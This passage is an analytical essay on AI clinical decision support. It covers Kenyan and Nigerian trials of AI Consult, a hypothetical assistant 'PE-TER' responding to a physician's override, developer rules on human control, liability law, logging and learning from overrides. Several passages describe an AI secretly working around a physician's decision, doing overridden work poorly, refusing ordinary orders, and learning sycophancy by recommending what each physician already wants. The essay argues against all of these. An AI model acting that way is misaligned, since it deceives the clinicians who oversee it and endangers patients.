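The first version gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button and chose what kind she wanted, usually a short summary. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the 2025 study of the second version, reports that the first version was used in about 60% of visits.

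Staff told Obong'o and colleagues why they didn't use the tool. An officer might not consult it if a case looked familiar, and some kept it for complex or ambiguous patients. Internet connections were unreliable, and the model sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya. It also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Officers who are wrong but feel sure have no reason to request the tool's advice, and Obong'o and colleagues concluded that such overconfidence will make a tool less useful if clinicians must ask for it.

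Officers who did ask the AI for advice often ignored it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from this version. The officer's first notes raised a safety concern in 547 of them, and the AI's advice removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of those (22%). The physicians also judged that 115 of the AI's responses contained harmful advice, which officers adopted at least partly in 67 cases (58%).

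Officers' apparent preference for bad advice over good comes from an unfair comparison. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, but had to change her plan to follow a good correction. Such endorsements are still harmful, because they are the false confirmation that Pozzi and colleagues warn about.

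### Green, yellow and red

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 to run automatically. The software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer completes an important field, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or drugs, and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Only red interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

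Yellow alerts can help clinicians catch serious conditions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

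Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient by then, and it was awkward to take it back. Checking after each field lets the officer see an objection while she can still change her mind in private.

Acknowledging a red pop-up while typing in another field also triggered a bug. The software treated the acknowledgement as leaving the field, so it checked the officer's half-written note and could produce another pop-up. Engineers found this loop in testing and removed it.

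Penda set the thresholds mostly by rewriting the model's instructions, which define each colour and give examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because an officer can't sensibly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required much longer notes than the clinics normally keep, so Penda relaxed that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the software also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda made these adjustments to prevent alert fatigue, and needed people who knew what an ordinary visit looked like to make them.

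The green tick was a late addition. Without it, officers waited after each field in case an alert was coming. The waits grew longer when many officers used the system at once, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models to keep waits short.

The system didn't always take account of an officer's reasons. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything", which is a good reason to avoid tablets. When an assistant repeats an objection that a clinician has already answered, clinicians learn to stop explaining their decisions.

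### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study reports 39,849 visits, but the groups in its table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account lists 20,859 visits for the AI group, while the table lists 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

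A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the AI, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, so the exact percentages are less certain.

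OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are authors. Random assignment and blinded rating limit how far this could have biased the result, but OpenAI was still helping to evaluate its own model.

The software achieved little at first. In February, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Officers with the AI left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as officers who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told each one how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed near 40%. Penda also fixed technical faults during this time, including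 red alerts that didn't reliably appear, so the drop can't be attributed to these efforts alone.

Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. These responses came before the officer had seen any advice on that part of the visit, so the drop suggests that officers were avoiding mistakes unprompted. They may also have learned to write notes that draw fewer alerts. Language-model raters generally found larger improvements than physician raters did, and the study mentions this kind of adaptation as a possible reason.

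Ranking officers by unresolved red alerts counts a sound override as a failure. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of officers left no red alerts unresolved, yet some of the alerts they resolved must have been wrong. A hospital that wants physicians to exercise judgement should rank them, if it ranks them at all, on a reviewed sample of alerts, and give credit for rejecting the wrong ones.

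### The 2026 trial

The 2025 study mainly examined errors in the notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, they randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know the group assignments phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

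The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This interval is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI.

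Both figures can be correct. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse. The invented figures below illustrate this.

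| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI helps in each clinic, but the combined results make it look harmful because three-quarters of the AI group's patients attended the clinic where failure was common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. This kind of imbalance probably explains the trial's result, but the article doesn't give each clinic's failure rate, which would confirm it.

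The adjusted estimate favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, and the estimate for a clinic with few failures depends little on that clinic's own data.

### What officers did with the red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow 23.2%. The trial's flow diagram lets readers separate the responses to good and bad advice.

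| Reviewers' rating of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones, so they filtered the advice to some extent. But they followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts at least partly, and they were about as likely to follow an unsafe alert fully as a safe one. The figures for unsafe alerts are rough because there were only 42. The article's discussion doesn't include what happened to those patients, although independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's deaths or hospitalisations to the AI.

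The reviewers found the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, but in most of these the officer had partly followed the alert. Of the 716 unjustified responses, 487 followed the alert partly, 214 refused it and 15 followed it fully.

The verdicts on officers also match the verdicts on the alerts suspiciously closely. The reviewers approved the officer's decision in 180 of the 195 cases where she fully followed the alert, and 180 of those 195 alerts were judged safe. They approved 18 of the 232 refusals, and 17 of the refused alerts were judged unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues don't show whether these are the same cases, but it looks as if the reviewers called an officer "justified" mainly when she fully followed a safe alert or rejected an unsafe one.

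An officer can have good reasons for doing only half of what an alert recommends. The patient may not be able to afford the test, or may have told the officer something that the officer didn't write down. A reviewer who has only the record can't see this. If officers recorded a brief reason whenever they declined part of an alert, reviewers could separate sound overrides from careless ones, and Penda would learn which alerts to fix.

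### Why better notes did not become better health

The reviewers preferred the AI group's notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calls the overall result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

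The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners correctly assumed that 2% of control patients would have a treatment failure, but they also assumed that the AI would halve that rate, which few medical interventions do. Confirming a 23% reduction in the odds of treatment failure would take about 40,000 patients, by a standard calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for grouping patients by officer. Deaths and hospitalisations were rarer still, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group, far too few to show that the AI prevents them or that it is safe. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that studying such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and Mateen told NPR it would take about 139,000.

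Most errors in primary care also do no visible harm within two weeks. The 2025 study's figures imply that about 57% of visits without the AI, and 49% with it, contained a treatment error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, 4.3% of those seen without the AI and 3.8% of those seen with it said they weren't feeling better. A child with a cold recovers with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. The harm from that antibiotic, or from untreated high blood pressure, may take years to appear, so a call on day 14 won't detect it.

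In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients were probably dissatisfied when they left without a drug. A trial that counts return visits could make an AI look worse for persuading officers not to write useless prescriptions. The physicians who judged each failure in the 2026 trial may have screened out some of these cases, however.

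Any benefit must also have been smaller because officers often did not fully follow the advice. They ignored 206 of the 918 safe red alerts and followed most of the others only in part. Penda's campaign that spring had added incentives to use the tool, but the trial added none. The trial also began in the same clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the control group may have recently used AI Consult and kept habits they had learned from it. That would make the two groups more alike.

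Failing to act on an alert can occasionally be fatal. During the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the alerts weren't yet reliably visible. If nobody responds to an alert this grave, the software should call a second person.

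A newer model would probably help most by catching errors that GPT-4o missed. It may not improve the alerts that officers already received, since most of those were sound. In the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where AI Consult's last response on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last response on treatment was green.

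The AI may also have improved the notes more than the care. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, and fuller notes make a plan look better to a reviewer. The trial measured some of what officers did, and little of it changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group got antibiotics, and officers with the AI were no more likely to diagnose or treat high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

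### A Nigerian study with physicians in the room

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with three years' training examined each patient, wrote a plan and could revise it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

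The health workers said the AI's advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, but the advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they caught no more cases of any of the three conditions.

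For 59 selected patients, academic physicians who had only the records found an error rate 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which wasn't significant. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians on site may have known which patients would never keep up a more aggressive treatment.

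Abaluck and colleagues also found that the health workers were barely better than chance at identifying which recommendations would bring their plans closer to the physician's. Since the Kenyan reviewers also worked from records, part of the improvement they saw may be in how the records were written. The Nigerian study doesn't prove this, because it involved less experienced staff and different software, and none of its patients were treated on the AI's advice.

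Researchers have begun to run randomised trials of language models in other parts of medicine, and Agweyu and colleagues cite one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. The most informative next trial of an assistant that objects to clinicians' decisions would probably enrol sicker patients. If treatment failed in 20% of them instead of 2%, about 4,700 patients would be enough to detect the same 23% reduction in the odds of failure. A trial on hospital wards would include such patients and also show how physicians respond to the alerts. Researchers could have someone examine a sample of the patients in person, as the Kano physicians did, so that the results wouldn't depend on the quality of the notes.

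## Who answers for the decision and what is recorded

After the infant's death in the 2025 Kenyan study, nobody could tell whether the clinical officer had seen the red alerts. A hospital that uses an assistant like PE-TER needs records that can settle such questions. It also has to decide how the assistant should behave after a clinician overrides it and before the outcome is known.

### After the override

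Dr. Parker has read PE-TER's objection, given her reasons and confirmed that she wants monitoring without an anticoagulant. PE-TER should file the plan and do its share of the work properly, including the overnight checks of pulse and oxygen. Doing the work poorly would be more dangerous than refusing it, because she would believe the checks were running.

PE-TER should refuse some orders. If a physician confirmed a tenfold overdose of heparin, for example, PE-TER should decline to enter it and tell her at once. She could still place the order by hand, which a hard stop would prevent, and the pharmacist and the hospital's fixed dose rules would still apply. PE-TER should decline only the dangerous part and carry on with the rest. It should refuse only unlawful orders and orders that no careful physician would give, or refusal will become a way to win ordinary arguments.

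PE-TER should never work around Dr. Parker. It could book the leg ultrasound under a standing protocol without telling her, or queue an anticoagulant for the night doctor to sign among a dozen other orders. Either might help this patient, but PE-TER is only 65% sure that treatment is better, so in about a third of such cases it would be quietly replacing the better plan. Greater confidence wouldn't make this safe, because an assistant with faulty reasoning can be just as confident. Dr. Parker also bases later decisions on what she thinks the patient is receiving. If she doesn't know about the anticoagulant, she may go ahead with a procedure that makes the patient bleed.

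PE-TER's assessment should stay in the record, in a line or two beside the physician's reasons, so that the night doctor doesn't mistake her decision for a joint one.

PE-TER should raise the issue again if the patient's condition changes, since Dr. Parker based her decision on the facts she had that evening. It could agree on triggers with her in advance: "I will raise this again if oxygen falls below 92%, the pulse stays above 110 or the ultrasound finds a clot." These thresholds are invented, and she can correct any that don't suit the patient. Agreeing on them also helps keep PE-TER from nagging her, because it has no reason to return to the subject until one is met or new evidence arrives.

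### What developers publish about human control

Some developers now publish rules for how their models should respond to human control. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the draft forbids models to resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, or to hide what they have done from human auditors. It also requires a model to fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code to complete it. Secretly booking the ultrasound would break at least the spirit of these rules.

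The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, so it wouldn't apply to a Microsoft product that runs on another company's model. Microsoft isn't yet training models on it, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. In a hospital, the developer is whoever configures the assistant, and Dr. Parker is a user. The hospital could therefore have the assistant log every disagreement, and she couldn't switch that off by asking. Microsoft's draft has a similar order. Both documents let the hospital set how much a physician may decide.

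Some of OpenAI's defaults suit a ward well. If the assistant can't follow one instruction, it should say so and follow the others where possible. Text inside a document carries no authority by itself, so PE-TER would learn from a chart note reading "do not mention anticoagulation again" what somebody wanted, but would not have to obey it.

Other defaults need adjusting. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level, so a resident who typed "start heparin" in the same conversation could override Dr. Parker's plan. The hospital would have to specify who is in charge of the patient. When two of OpenAI's highest rules conflict, the model is supposed to default to inaction, which is sensible for most software but could leave a sick patient without a plan. An earlier version of the rules, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), lets the assistant "politely push back" on requests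 that run counter to the user's best interests, but in a hospital the patient's interests matter most, and the patient usually isn't the user.

OpenAI said in the 2025 version of the document that its production models did not yet fully follow it. OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), and an October update covers human intent and oversight (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

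In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. Anthropic compares Claude to a conscientious objector, who may disagree strongly and decline to take part but may not lie or sabotage. If Claude gives less than its full effort, it should make that clear. Of these rules, Anthropic's come closest to what a clinical assistant needs after a physician overrides it.

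These documents are general and mainly about keeping people in control of AI, a bigger matter than a dispute over one patient's treatment. A model could accept every correction and shutdown and still flatter physicians. It could also carry out Dr. Parker's order without sharing the opinion behind it, and these rules don't require it to pretend to agree.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software as a medical device unless it meets conditions set by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To meet them, the software must work from medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. PE-TER would be a device if it read the CT scan itself, but might not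 be if it worked from the radiologist's report and showed Dr. Parker its reasons.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software for giving a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. That probably wouldn't help PE-TER, because monitoring and anticoagulation are both defensible here, so it might have to present both to stay exempt. The sepsis experiment, however, favoured a single recommendation. PE-TER could list both plans and still say which it favours, but its maker would need legal advice on whether the FDA would accept that.

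Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. AI that counts as a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which would normally include software that recommends treatment. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to a year.

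State laws may add protections. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, requires a physician or other qualified professional to make the decision when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. It limits insurers' use of AI but doesn't protect a hospital physician who overrides an AI assistant.

None of these laws specifies how a court should judge Dr. Parker if her patient is harmed. In a malpractice case, her liability usually depends on whether she acted as a reasonably careful physician would have, and the record of her disagreement with PE-TER could become evidence.

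### What to log and who should see it

The log should let someone reconstruct the disagreement without relying on anyone's memory.

| What the software should log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The AI's first assessment, with its evidence and confidence | Shows what it concluded before the physician could influence it |
| The exact message, when it appeared and whether anyone opened it | Separates advice the physician rejected from advice nobody saw |
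| The physician's decision and reason | Shows what she knew and considered |
| The version of the model and its instructions | The developer may have replaced both by the time anyone asks |
| Later changes in the assessment or plan | Shows whether anyone responded to new findings |

The software should record only what it detects. If Dr. Parker opened the message for two seconds while answering the phone, the log should show that it was open for two seconds, not that she considered and rejected the advice.

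The treating team needs only a summary of both opinions, Dr. Parker's reason and what would reopen the question. Quality reviewers need the full log, and so does Dr. Parker, who should be able to add a correction without erasing the original. The software company may need some of the log to fix errors, with the patient's identity removed. Patients can often obtain their records, so Dr. Parker should assume that this patient may read the entry, and tell them about the disagreement before they do.

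The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require hospitals to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but a malpractice claim can easily start later than that. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may lose evidence that would have cleared its physician or helped the patient.

### How a logged dissent could look in court

If Dr. Parker's patient has a second, disabling clot, the patient's lawyer could use the log to show that PE-TER had warned Dr. Parker, and her lawyer could use it to show that she read the warning, explained her reasons and arranged close monitoring. If the log contains only "AI recommendation overridden", it helps the patient's lawyer far more. Recording PE-TER's 65% confidence, the risks on both sides and Dr. Parker's reason makes it harder for anyone to claim, with hindsight, that the right choice was obvious.

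Experiments with members of the public suggest that Dr. Parker has cause for concern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study in which 2,000 American adults read about a physician whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Dr. Parker would be in the weakest position if a jury regarded anticoagulation as the standard treatment, because she would have departed from both the standard and the AI's advice.

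In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to act as jurors in a case of a missed diagnosis. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms tended to help the radiologist. A hospital should therefore record how often PE-TER's objections turn out to be right, so that a jury shown one correct warning can also learn how many earlier ones were wrong.

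Accepting the AI's advice doesn't guarantee protection from blame either. A panel of British patients considered a case in which treatment had gone badly and there was no clear national guidance. They expected people to blame the clinician for accepting the AI's suggestion, and especially for rejecting it. Real jurors would hear experts and deliberate, so their verdicts may differ. But long before any trial, fear of blame can lead physicians to follow advice they don't believe. If logging makes this more common, it could make their decisions worse.

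This is still a poor argument for keeping no log. Without one, nobody could show that the AI had been wrong, or that the physician never received its warning. A fair log should hold evidence about the hospital and the software company as well as Dr. Parker. For example, if reviewers had told the company a year earlier that PE-TER overstated the risk of small clots, a physician who followed its advice shouldn't have to answer for the result alone.

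### Telling physicians who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether telling physicians who is responsible changes their diagnoses. Liu and Wu randomised 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese research platform and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After giving a first diagnosis, the physician saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise the first diagnosis if the two differed.

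One group received no statement about responsibility. Physicians in the other groups read a statement at the start and saw prompts during the cases. Depending on the group, these assigned the physician full responsibility, divided it equally between clinician and AI, or used what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, in which the reminder appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
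|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Holding physicians fully responsible made no detectable difference. Sharing responsibility equally made their calibration much worse. It also lowered their accuracy, though that difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.07). A reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

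The idea is attractive and easy to copy, but parts of the result are puzzling. The equal and dynamic groups started with similar accuracy and revised their diagnoses about equally often, yet finished 22 points apart. One group must have revised far more wisely than the other, and Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, which would help explain the difference. The confidence figure of 0.040 probably compares average confidence with average accuracy, in which case it doesn't show that physicians knew which of their answers to doubt. If it were an average over individual cases, physicians would have known with near certainty whether each answer was right, which seems implausible. The groups also ended up with exactly 24 people each, which simple randomisation of 96 people would produce only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the platform may have filled quotas.

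No one in the experiment faced a lawsuit or an injured patient. The dynamic reminder may have worked just by telling physicians to look again, and a message like "please recheck the evidence" might work as well without mentioning responsibility. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians could grow tired of such reminders. A hospital could try a reminder only when PE-TER seriously disagrees with a physician, and check whether it makes physicians more accurate or only more likely to follow the AI.

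### Learning from overrides

Each override could also help a developer improve the AI. Singh and colleagues compare overrides to the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A physician who rejects one treatment and orders another has made such a choice, and the hospital can often see what happened to the patient.

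All the authors list the company Altitude as their affiliation, and the framework grew out of a live deployment under contracts that reward good patient outcomes. They argue that such contracts produce the best overrides to learn from, a conclusion that would suit a company with access to that data. They haven't yet reported test results for the framework, but their classification of overrides is still useful. The examples here come from the embolism case.

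| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient reports black stools that aren't in the chart | The information the AI receives |
| Judgement | A specialist has the same facts and weighs them differently | Possibly the recommendation |
| Workflow | Nobody can do the ultrasound tonight | Nothing in the medical advice |
| Protocol | The hospital requires a haematologist's approval first | The AI's knowledge of local rules |
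| Capability | A resident has never started this drug in kidney disease | The support that comes with the advice |

The override categories don't include patient preference. If the software filed Dr. Parker's override under judgement, PE-TER could learn that monitoring is better for all patients with small clots, when the reason for the override was that this patient feared bleeding more than most.

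The last category is there to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a correct recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out, and 15 more skilled clinicians accept it. A system that counts every response equally will learn to stop recommending the treatment. They would instead weight each response by the clinician's estimated skill in that area:

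weight = β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is the clinician's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, β₀ is the weight that even an unskilled clinician gets, and β₁ is the extra weight for skill. Suppose κ is 0.2 for the 35 and 0.9 for the 15. In a simple weighted count with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the rejections add up to 10.5 and the acceptances to 15, so the correct recommendation survives. With β₀ = 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and it doesn't. The correction works only if somebody chooses suitable weights.

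Estimating skill is harder still. In this framework, a clinician counts as more skilled when the AI's current model of good treatment predicts her choices well. An excellent physician who often disagrees with a mistaken AI could therefore get a low score, and her objections would count for less. The AI would then learn mostly from clinicians who already agree with it. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. That is the right check, but it's difficult to do well because physicians may override the AI more often for sicker patients, whose outcomes would make the overrides look worse than they were.

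Their definition of a good recommendation also depends on how the organisation is paid. They intend this to reward early, effective treatment, but under a different contract the same method could teach an AI to recommend whatever brings in money.

The opposite danger is that PE-TER learns to agree with physicians. If its developer rewards it for advice that physicians accept, the easiest way to improve is to predict what each physician already wants to do and recommend that. For the same patient, it would learn to recommend monitoring to Dr. Parker and anticoagulation to her more aggressive colleague. Overrides would fall, and the hospital might mistake that for progress. This would be sycophancy learned from clinical data, and it would be harder to notice than a model backing down in conversation because no one would see the recommendation change.

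The mistake could then become permanent. Singh and colleagues describe clinicians whose organisation has trained them to refer too few patients to heart specialists. The clinicians override the AI's referral advice until it stops giving any. They then have no referral suggestions to accept or reject, so no new data can correct the AI. Patients who needed a specialist get worse, and nobody connects this to the missing advice. Singh and colleagues recommend checking the system against guidelines, watching for recommendations it has stopped making, and periodically testing those recommendations on cases kept out of training.

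A developer could reduce the danger further by training only on overrides that independent reviewers have examined, and by never using acceptance alone as a reward. Before each update, it should also rerun a fixed set of cases in which a physician argues with the AI, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. If the new version yields more often to the wrong arguments, the hospital should keep the old one, even if physicians prefer the new one.
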